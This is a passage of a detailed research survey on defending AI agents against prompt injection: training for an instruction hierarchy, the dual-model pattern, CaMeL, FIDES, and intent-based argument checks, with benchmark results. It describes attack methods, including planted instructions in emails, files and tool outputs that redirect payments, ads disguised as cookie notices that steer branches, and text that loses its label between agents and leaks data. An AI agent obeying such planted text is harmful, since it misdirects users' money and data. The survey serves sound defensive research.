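Guo and colleagues built the training tasks by having a language model write high-ranking instructions that were easy to follow, such as to include a particular word or keep a password secret. Each task had a blank for a lower-ranking message and a small program to grade the response. The researchers used programs because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a grader that is itself a language model.

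A second model, the attacker, then filled the gap. It wrote a message meant to make the model in training break the higher-ranking instruction, checked whether it worked, and revised it, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training answered the final version several times. The program scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker never changed, but it had to find stronger attacks as its target improved.

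Some tasks contained harmless requests written to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranking message had described as not confidential. Refusing these requests counted as a failure, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything that mentioned a password.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The average share of conflicts in which it kept to the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. When people adapted their attacks to its responses, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The gains were uneven, and in one test of conflicts between system and developer messages the share stayed at 86%. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but its answers became slightly less appealing. It beat OpenAI's older o1 model in 71% of comparisons on everyday questions before the training and 66% after,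 and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

These results are evidence against Ye and colleagues' suspicion that such a model has only memorized familiar attacks. The trained model also did better against attacks it had not seen, including ones that impersonated a system message. But most of the tests involved conflicts between system, developer and user messages, not tools. Guo and colleagues do report that the model scored at the top of an internal OpenAI test of instructions planted in tool outputs. That test used a fixed set of attacks, which is easier to defend against than an attacker who can keep trying different wordings.

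Later researchers have tried to make the ranking finer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends it to five levels and gives serious violations more weight in training. The model should learn more from letting a tool output override the platform's safety rules than from letting it override a style preference, because overriding the safety rules is worse.

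Developers could also change how the model represents its input. The software could mark every token with its source as it enters the model, instead of marking only the edges of each message. Text from a web page would then be marked throughout, and nothing an attacker wrote could remove the marks. The model would still need training to act on them, and they would not expose a forged comment within a tool output.

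### What a learned ranking can't promise

Training changes how likely a behaviour is, but it can't rule any behaviour out. A model that withstands 88% of determined attacks fails in about 12%. If an attacker had a 12% chance on each try and the tries were independent, at least one of five tries would succeed nearly half the time. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures should do better than that, and one who repeats a hopeless idea will do worse, but planting another email takes either of them almost no effort.

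A learned ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* argues that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training teaches the model to give more influence to anything with a privileged label. Better training therefore makes a labelling mistake more harmful. One such mistake is placing tool descriptions written by strangers in the system prompt. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, and warns that it may otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish planted instructions from the developer's own.

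Neither company claims that training is enough. OpenAI stated in the 2025 Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document and that changing a model's behaviour cannot address every risk. It presents the Spec as one part of a strategy that also includes usage policies, testing and monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company repeated in October 2026 that its models fall short and added that it is exploring new training methods. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

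Extra layers help if they fail in different circumstances. If planted instructions got past the model 10% of the time and a separate check missed 10% of those, only 1% of the attacks would succeed. This assumes that attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the check. The confirmation prompts in Choi and colleagues' tests did not meet that condition, because the developer had to judge each command by the model's own explanation.

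## The view that the plan should be fixed before tool outputs are read

A trained model has to judge every piece of text it reads, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. Some security researchers therefore want an agent to plan its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any tool output. Text in an email or on a web page would then arrive too late to add or replace a step, however convincing it was. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, supports this approach. One of his reasons, given in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), is that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

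### Two models instead of one

The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting an assistant into two language models and a piece of ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model can call tools. It receives the user's request but never the untrusted text that the tools return. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The controller runs the tool calls and passes material between the models.

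Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1, and then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, which the controller replaces with the summary when it displays the reply to the user. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model can't send, delete or buy anything.

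Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

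Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and mentions that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there could make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

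Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models, records where each value came from, and adds policies that set what the agent may do with a value based on its origin.

### Paying Alice under CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Alice $100, and says that her account number is in her latest email. CaMeL's planner, which is the privileged model, sees this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language, along these lines:

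```
message = latest_email(sender="Alice")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", message)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=100)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and tags it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags record a value's sources and who may read it. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number. Because the number came from the email, the interpreter tags it with the same source.

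Before running the third line, the interpreter applies the payment tool's policy, a short Python function that checks the tags. The policy might accept an account number only if the user typed it or had already saved it as a payee. A number from an email would fail, and the system would either refuse the payment or ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contains text telling the agent to pay Mallory, the planner never reads it, so the text can't add a second payment or change the amount. According to *CaMeLoT*, a planted instruction can only alter the value of a variable, but in this program that variable determines who gets the money. The payment's safety therefore depends on the policy. If the policy accepted any well-formed account number, CaMeL would carry out the right plan and still pay Mallory.

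*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan itself control-flow integrity, a term from older computer security work. An agent has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Because these descriptions are trusted, a malicious one would still reach the planner, and CaMeL's designers assume that they are honest.

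### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

Software can apply such policies automatically if it has a rule for labelling values that come from several sources. The usual method is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves through a system. The simplest version has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the agent derives a new value from two others, it combines their labels with an operation written ⊔:

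T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The rule is cautious because the result gets the label U even if the untrusted input had no effect on it.

Confidentiality labels work in a similar way. Each label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and a combined label keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering his email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who shouldn't see them yet, has also emailed him. The agent has read both emails, so only Alex may read what it writes next, and it can't send a reply to Marco without asking. The labels prevented a leak even though nobody attacked the agent.

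A tool call has a label of its own, separate from the labels of the values in it:

send_money^ℓ (recipient^r, amount^a)

ℓ shows whether untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call, while r and a show whether the recipient and the amount are trusted. In the program for paying Alice, the planner decided on the payment before anyone read the email, so ℓ is T. The account number came from the email, so r is U, but the email supplied this argument to a call that was already part of the plan.

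A tool output has more influence if it decides which branch of a program runs. Suppose the user says to pay Alice only if her email confirms that she finished the work. The planner can write both possibilities into the program, and the email then determines whether the payment happens. But it can only select from the branches the planner wrote, so it can't introduce a payment to Mallory. Control-flow integrity permits this kind of branching, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, although a false email could still trigger a payment for unfinished work.

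Sometimes the agent needs to use an untrusted value for something sensitive. Endorsement means deliberately accepting the value for that use by changing its label from U to T. The user could endorse Alice's account number after checking it with her, or a policy could endorse certain values in advance. An endorsed value can still be false, but someone with authority has chosen to rely on it.

### How FIDES hides what it reads

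Microsoft researchers built these labels into FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. CaMeL's planner writes a complete program at the start, but the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can read trusted tool outputs between steps. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see the date of a bank transaction but not the description that somebody else wrote.

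The planner can pass a hidden variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the variable, but everything it decides afterwards then gets the label U, and the policies block payments and other consequential actions.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to look at reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if the hotel's rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted, so the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether the rating is above 4. The planner accepts only true or false, and reads that answer instead of the reviews. In the full design, the software restricts the quarantined model's output to the permitted answers, so it cannot contain a planted instruction.

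Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer for consequential actions, since the untrusted text has contributed only one bit of information. This endorsement by rule greatly restricts what an attacker can ask for, but one bit can still matter a lot, since here it decides whether the user pays for a hotel room.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, and plants instructions in the data their tools return. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many of the planted instructions achieve the attacker's goal.

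When Costa and colleagues ran these tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined and rejected all three. For example, the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a harmful call, even if a policy then blocks it.

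When FIDES ran without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted text and acting on it. An ordinary agent with the policies withstood every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than before. Hiding untrusted data therefore mainly helps the agent complete tasks while the policies are in force.

The following results are for o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, when nobody was attacking it. The last row gives the share of tasks whose right steps depend on what the tools return.

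| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on tool outputs | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES lost only 5.5 percentage points on office tasks but 40 points on banking. The losses were largest in the two areas where many tasks require the agent to read something before it knows what to do. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at working with hidden variables. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better.

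Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as saying it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but it too completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL and FIDES papers for a loss of up to 30% on the benchmark.

Kolluri and colleagues, who work on the same line of research at Microsoft, think this comparison is unfair to protected agents. An ordinary agent scores high because it acts freely, but products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks this way. FIDES, which had to ask only when an action broke a policy, completed 50.1%.

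They also built an improved version of FIDES, called PRUDENTIA, which completed 59.1%. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for steps the policies allow. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

This is a good reply for people who would otherwise have to approve each action, but it matters less to someone who lets an ordinary agent run unsupervised and accepts the risk. The count also assumes that users approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, which Choi and colleagues' tests give reason to doubt. A mistake matters more when the user endorses a whole email, because if one of the ten items is a planted instruction, the single approval covers it too.

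### A false value in the right slot

Fixing the plan does not establish whether the account number in an email is really Alice's. The FIDES results provide little evidence about this danger. Costa and colleagues' general rule permits a consequential call only if both the call and the values in it are trusted. For the AgentDojo tests, however, they used a weaker payment policy that checked the call's label but ignored the values' labels. In the notation above, it required ℓ to be T but allowed r to be U. If the planner decided to pay Alice and passed along a hidden account number from an email, this policy would allow the payment even if the number was Mallory's.

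FIDES can enforce the stricter rule, but that rule would also block the payment when the number was correct, unless the user endorsed it. A banking agent would then have to interrupt its user whenever payment details came from an email or a bill. Choi and colleagues found that such strictness can stop an agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

Labels can also be wrong about what deserves trust, as when a policy trusts saved payees and somebody has altered one of the entries.

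The CaMeL paper acknowledges much of this. In a passage Willison quotes, it says that prompt injection is not fully solved, that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests can wear people down. Willison welcomes CaMeL as the first defence he has seen that offers strong guarantees. But he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult himself after two decades in the field.

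An attacker may also want only to change what the agent tells its user. In AgentDojo, for example, one planted instruction is meant to make an AI travel agent praise a particular place. FIDES does not prevent this, because the agent takes no forbidden action and reveals nothing private. Costa and colleagues suggest marking such text as low-integrity when the agent displays it, which would at least warn the user.

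### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the right steps depend on the list. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the tools returned, and data-dependent otherwise.

Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are data-dependent because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES can open the file, but it then can't make the payment described there. The FIDES paper describes most of the system's failures with GPT-4o as intended behaviour, since a policy that let untrusted files direct payments would be useless. But the user asked the agent to follow the file, and the file's untrusted label doesn't record that delegation.

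The designers can reduce the problem by having the planner write branches for whatever it expects to find, or ask the quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers. An agent that sorts email could choose from a list of actions such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the message or sending an out-of-office reply. These methods work when somebody can list the possible actions beforehand. Otherwise, the user has to endorse the text or approve the actions, and some users leave tasks open because they don't want to make those choices.

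Fixing the plan in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because they normally look again before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) still had a planner write the whole program without seeing the screen. To choose each branch, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen and then tests a prediction, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

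The researchers tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, using the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed while watching the screen normally. With a fixed plan and Claude reading the screen, the agent completed 28% of these on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require somebody to recognize which attempt worked. On a real computer, the failed attempts might also have changed or deleted things before the successful one began.

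Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on the screen than they appear to, and expect fixed plans to work better as planners improve. Their results partly support this view. The best of nine models tested as planners completed 12 of 17 tasks, and changing the model that read the screen made little difference. The fixed plan used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it reran the planner with the full history at every step.

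They also found a serious weakness, which they call branch steering. An advertiser can make an ad look like a cookie notice. Because the plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicks the ad, which opens the advertiser's site. Checking the page's code or consulting another model did not reliably stop such attacks. A policy can check the recipient of a payment, but it can't judge a click at certain coordinates without relying on the untrusted screen. They argue that an attacker can still only use actions that the plan contains, and that steering a specific plan, such as a transfer of funds, would require several coordinated deceptions.

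### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

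The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into the instruction it wrote for the messaging agent, which treats instructions from the coordinator as its user's request. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the planted text as part of that request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next.

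To solve this, the researchers send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that the data keeps its label. They tested this with five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The failure was therefore rare in their tests, but a fixed plan is meant to rule it out. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

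### Use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which contains a planted instruction to publish a file of secrets. In the configuration shown, the main model reads the report directly. The model may start to follow the instruction by opening the file, but the software then blocks the agent from posting a public comment because the agent has read private data.

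The planted text therefore adds a step in this example, since the user never asked the agent to open the file. The policies block only the step that would cause the leak. By default, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model, which gives stronger protection. But it also defaults to treating output from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label creates a security gap and gets no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the second default.

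Microsoft and GitHub have also added optional labels to the server that agents use to access GitHub, and experimental support for those labels to GitHub's command-line coding agent. Microsoft says this support does not yet cover all of the server's tools or any other servers. The server labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted, so anyone who can add text to a private repository can influence what the agent does.

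Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, credits the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration for the browser's defences. But Chrome's planner still chooses its actions as it reads web pages. A separate model, which Google keeps away from untrusted pages, approves or rejects each action the planner proposes.

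## The view that each action should be checked against the user's request

An agent that fixes its plan in advance has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. Other researchers let the agent read anything and change its plan freely, but before each action runs, they compare it with a record of what the user authorized. Planted text might still cause the model to attempt a payment to Mallory, but the payment would fail because the record doesn't cover it. The check sits between the model and its tools, so developers can often add it to an existing agent without redesigning how the agent plans.

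Surapani and colleagues point out that every tool call has both a history of how authority passed from the user to the agent and a history of where the content behind the call came from. Knowing only where a value came from can't establish that it is the value the user wanted.

### The manager and the legal team

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the third-quarter summary to "my manager", whose address is manager@company.com. If a web page supplies an attacker's address, a check on provenance (the record of where a value came from) will block the email. But the agent might instead pick legal-team@company.com from the company directory by mistake, without any attack. The same check would allow that email because the directory is a trusted source.

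*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such an address a trusted-but-unauthorized value. Such a value can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider. The paper introduces IntentFlow, a system built to catch these values.

IntentFlow first uses a language model to turn the user's request into an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorized, such as the action, recipient, file path, web address or meeting participants. Ordinary software then looks up phrases like "my manager" in an alias directory, a hand-maintained list of names and addresses. A similar registry covers the web addresses of services.

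The agent then works as usual. When it proposes a tool call, IntentFlow looks up the role of each argument in a table that comes with the tool. The table separates authority-bearing arguments, which determine whom or what the call reaches, from content. In an email, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are content. In a calendar event, the participants are authority-bearing and the description is content.

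IntentFlow also traces each value to its source. It labels the value as coming from the user, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture of sources or an unknown source. A value v for an argument a is safe only if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

where I is the intent contract, P is a policy on which sources may fill which roles, and ∧ means that both conditions must hold. The legal team's address meets the condition on provenance, because the directory is trusted. It fails the condition on intent, because the contract contains the manager's address.

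IntentFlow can make one of four decisions about the value: allow it, sanitize it by rewriting a content field, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. The whole call gets the most restrictive decision made about any of its arguments, so a harmless message can't make up for a wrong recipient. IntentFlow also computes a fingerprint of the approved call and checks it again just before the tool runs, in case the call has changed.

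Under this rule, if the user gave only Alice's name for the transfer, her account number would appear in neither the request nor the contract unless the alias directory already listed it. Without that entry, IntentFlow would block the payment or ask the user, even if the banking tool returned the correct number. Somebody has to enter Alice's number in the alias directory beforehand, and that directory can go out of date just as the company's can.

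### How IntentFlow performed

Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 200 artificial attacks involving email, calendars, files and database queries. With a check on provenance alone, 50.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 12.0% with IntentFlow. IntentFlow let through all 200 legitimate versions of the same tasks, but blocked four of 50 harder legitimate tasks.

None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded, nor did any of the 34 on database queries, which IntentFlow examines with separate rules. Of the 32 attacks on content and similar fields, 24 succeeded. An attacker could, for example, plant misleading text in the subject line of an email to the right person. The overall success rate of 12.0% therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of this kind the researchers included, and they don't claim that IntentFlow stops such attacks.

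Provenance contributed little in this test. A check on intent alone, without the database rules, let through 37.0% of the attacks, and the researchers calculate that provenance accounted for at most 16 of the 200 blocks. But the benchmark supplied a correct intent contract for every task, and provenance might have mattered more if a model had misread some requests.

The researchers also tested 50 cases in which a trusted internal source supplied the wrong value. Checking provenance alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped all 50 and completed the 50 matching legitimate tasks. A simplified version of CaMeL's check also stopped every wrong value, but it required each value to appear word for word in the request. It therefore refused 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or service by another name. IntentFlow completed those 16 tasks because its alias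 directory and registry contained the names.

It did much worse when it couldn't identify which service the user meant. In a separate test on service addresses, it stopped all 30 attacks but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A version that asked the user about unclear cases completed 28, though this assumes the user always answered correctly.

Real users are less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention after many requests. In the test of trusted-but-unauthorized values, the version of IntentFlow that asks for confirmation left 40 of the 50 attacks to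 the user, and a user who approved everything would have let all 40 through.

### What the benchmark supplied

The benchmark gave IntentFlow the correct contracts, the role of each argument and, in the main test, labels for the documents that contained planted text. A real system would have to infer much of this. When Ameur and colleagues had a model write the contracts for 400 of the tasks, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed, but they caution that these requests did little to test the model's ability to interpret them.

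Roles were harder to infer. On 150 arguments from six outside services, the researchers' method missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. Each missed argument skips the strict check, so an attacker could change a recipient that the system had mistaken for ordinary content. The researchers have not tested the complete system with both contracts and roles inferred.

The matching rule also has a gap, because IntentFlow accepts any value that appears in the user's request, even one the user mentioned for another purpose. If a user asks for a summary of a file, the file's path would also pass as a place to write, and the agent could overwrite the file.

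In one test, a live agent based on GPT-4o-mini proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow stopped all 17. It also completed 48 of 50 legitimate email tasks. The benchmark still supplied the contracts and identified the planted documents.

### Values, sources and ranges of actions

Other systems record permission less exactly. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a boss. The page should affect the body of the email but not the recipient. A single rule for the whole tool call would either block the legitimate email or let the page redirect it.

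Their system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. Each role requires a minimum level of trust. Like FIDES, PACT tracks trust as values move from tool to tool. When the researchers turned off this tracking between steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

PACT's contracts describe tools and don't record whom a particular user wants to reach. If the company directory is trusted to supply recipients, the legal team's address would pass. Ameur and colleagues tested an approximation of PACT's approach, not PACT itself, and it let through all 50 values that were trusted but unauthorized.

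Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe AuthGraph, a system that records which tool may supply each sensitive value in a particular task. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and AuthGraph writes an authorization graph that lists the expected tool calls and requires the flight code to come from the flight search. If the agent instead uses a flight code planted in a hotel listing, AuthGraph doesn't find that code in the flight search results and blocks the booking.

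This approach handles the lookup of Alice's number more easily because the record can name the banking tool as the source before anybody knows the number. But Ameur and colleagues point out that a rule allowing recipients from the company directory would accept the legal team's address as well as the manager's. Nobody has tested whether AuthGraph would write such a rule. The approach also can't help if someone corrupts the flight search itself.

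Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine exact values with named sources. An argument may have to match a value in the request or come from a particular field of a particular tool's output, or the agent may be free to choose it. If the user typed Alice's account number, ToolFence could record permission for the transfer like this:

(send_money, financial, recipient = Alice's number, amount = $100, uses = 1)

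The limit on uses prevents a duplicate payment after a time-out. ToolFence reserves the single use before it sends the money. If it can't tell whether the payment went through, it keeps the use reserved, so the agent can't pay Alice again until someone or something establishes what happened.

Exact values suit payments better than programming, where an agent can't know every edit in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which records the folders a coding agent may read or change and the commands it may run. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also records ranges of permitted actions and targets, along with who granted the permission and when it expires. These broader permissions give the agent more flexibility, but an attacker can use planted text to misuse anything they allow.

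### Keeping permissions outside the conversation

CapScope stores permissions in the software that runs the agent, where the model can neither read nor change them. Planted text can lead the model to request an action but can't add a permission. Before the agent reads any file, a separate call to a language model predicts what the task will need from the user's request and the names of the project's files. Software checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit for the whole task. File names can contain planted text too, but Bouras and colleagues did not test that.

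An experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests that a security policy works better when software outside the model enforces it than when it is only written in the prompt. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on simulated tasks in areas such as finance, law and programming. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defence, 17% with AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt, and 4% when software enforced the policy. However, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks with enforcement (75%) than with the prompt alone (86%).

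AIRGuard derives the permission for each step from the permission for the whole task. A step's permission can be narrower than the task's but not broader, and web pages and tool outputs cannot issue valid permissions. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions and may inspect, isolate or block an action if the estimate is high. A low estimate cannot authorize an action that the permission does not cover.

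CapScope uses the same idea to divide work between agents. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing login module. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. In the test results, the first agent finds a planted instruction to replace a security key in an ordinary source file. The task as a whole requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for both agents would allow the change. CapScope gives that permission only to the agent that edits the code, so the first agent can't make the change.

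Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repair tasks. The attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, 33 with a single policy tailored to the task, and 47 with no restrictions. In the three successful attacks on CapScope, the planted text was in a project instruction file that agents load automatically. The researchers attribute such cases to overly broad permissions, or to planted text that influenced how the coordinating agent divided the permissions. Tool outputs can therefore still affect which agent receives a permission, although they can't raise the limit for the task.

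### When the record has to grow

The initial record often leaves out a step that the task turns out to need. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the record omitted permission to edit the file. CapScope can ask the user to approve an addition, but the researchers turned that option off for their tests.

AuthGraph can extend its record without asking the user. For example, if a user wants the agent to answer urgent emails, the planner can't determine in advance which tools the replies will require. It marks that step for later planning and lists the tools that plan may use. When the agent reaches the step, the planner reads the emails and writes the next part of the record. Software rejects any unlisted tool, but an instruction planted in an email could still influence how the agent uses the listed ones.

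ToolFence stores tool outputs as evidence. They can supply a value that an existing permission calls for, but they can't create a permission. If a step has no permission, a separate language model reviews the proposed action and may approve it. In a test with Llama 3.3, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks under attack with this review and 35.8% without it.

The review also gives attackers an indirect way to affect the record. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look necessary, which may lead the reviewer to grant too broad a permission. On a benchmark of such drawn-out attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. The strict rule about tool outputs doesn't prevent this, because the reviewing model creates the permission and the planted text only influences the proposal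 it reviews.

### Results from different tests

The table gives a main result for each of the five systems, with the figure for an unprotected agent first in each pair.

| System | Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 46.4% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
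| AIRGuard | AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| CapScope | Code repair, Qwen3.5-flash | 62.7% → 4.0% | 96.0% → 90.7% |

AgentTrap hides attacks in add-on skills and helper scripts. Of the task figures, only CapScope's come from runs that included an attack.

These figures aren't enough to rank the systems. PACT's test included only 27 attacks, and an unprotected agent withstood 24 of them. Results also vary when researchers run each other's systems. CaMeL, using GPT-4o-mini, completed 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks in tests by Fan and colleagues and 48% in tests by Wang and colleagues.

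The comparison with CaMeL in the same study is better evidence for PACT's central claim. On the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, both systems stopped every attack, and PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher. But PACT has to identify the roles of arguments and the sources of values automatically, and on 20 real tools it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right.

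### When the request is ambiguous

The main objection to this view is that the record of the user's intent is usually a model's reading of an ambiguous request. If the model misreads the request, the check enforces that misreading. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of fixed rules for tool use, acknowledges that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

Ordinary requests leave out a great deal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see the user's identity documents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests phrases such as "the old one" when several files or settings fit the description. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well with unclear constraints and seldom asked for clarification.

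The check can fail even when the request is clear. In a ToolFence test, the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence found the number in the request and allowed the payment, although the user would not have wanted to pay that account.

One reply is that an attacker has little control over these mistakes if the model writes the record before it reads any tool output, as CaMeL's planner does with its program. Wang and colleagues rely on the same isolation for AuthGraph's initial record. A model might misread "my manager", but a web page couldn't cause that mistake. The isolation doesn't cover permissions the system adds later, and an attacker can still exploit a record that is too broad.

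The system could also tie each permission to the user's exact words. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model that plans the task has no tools. For each step, it submits a goal, a verbatim quotation from the user and the limits of the action. A smaller, trusted model compares this proposal with the user's request and writes the tool call itself, so it can carry out the authorized part and leave out the rest. When the planner added work that nobody had requested, this design completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. A design whose reviewer could only accept or reject whole commands completed it in 16.

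A quotation doesn't establish what the words refer to, though. If the user says to delete "the old one", the planner still chooses the file, and the trusted model can't look at the files to check. The researchers told it to decline when unsure, but that did not solve the problem.

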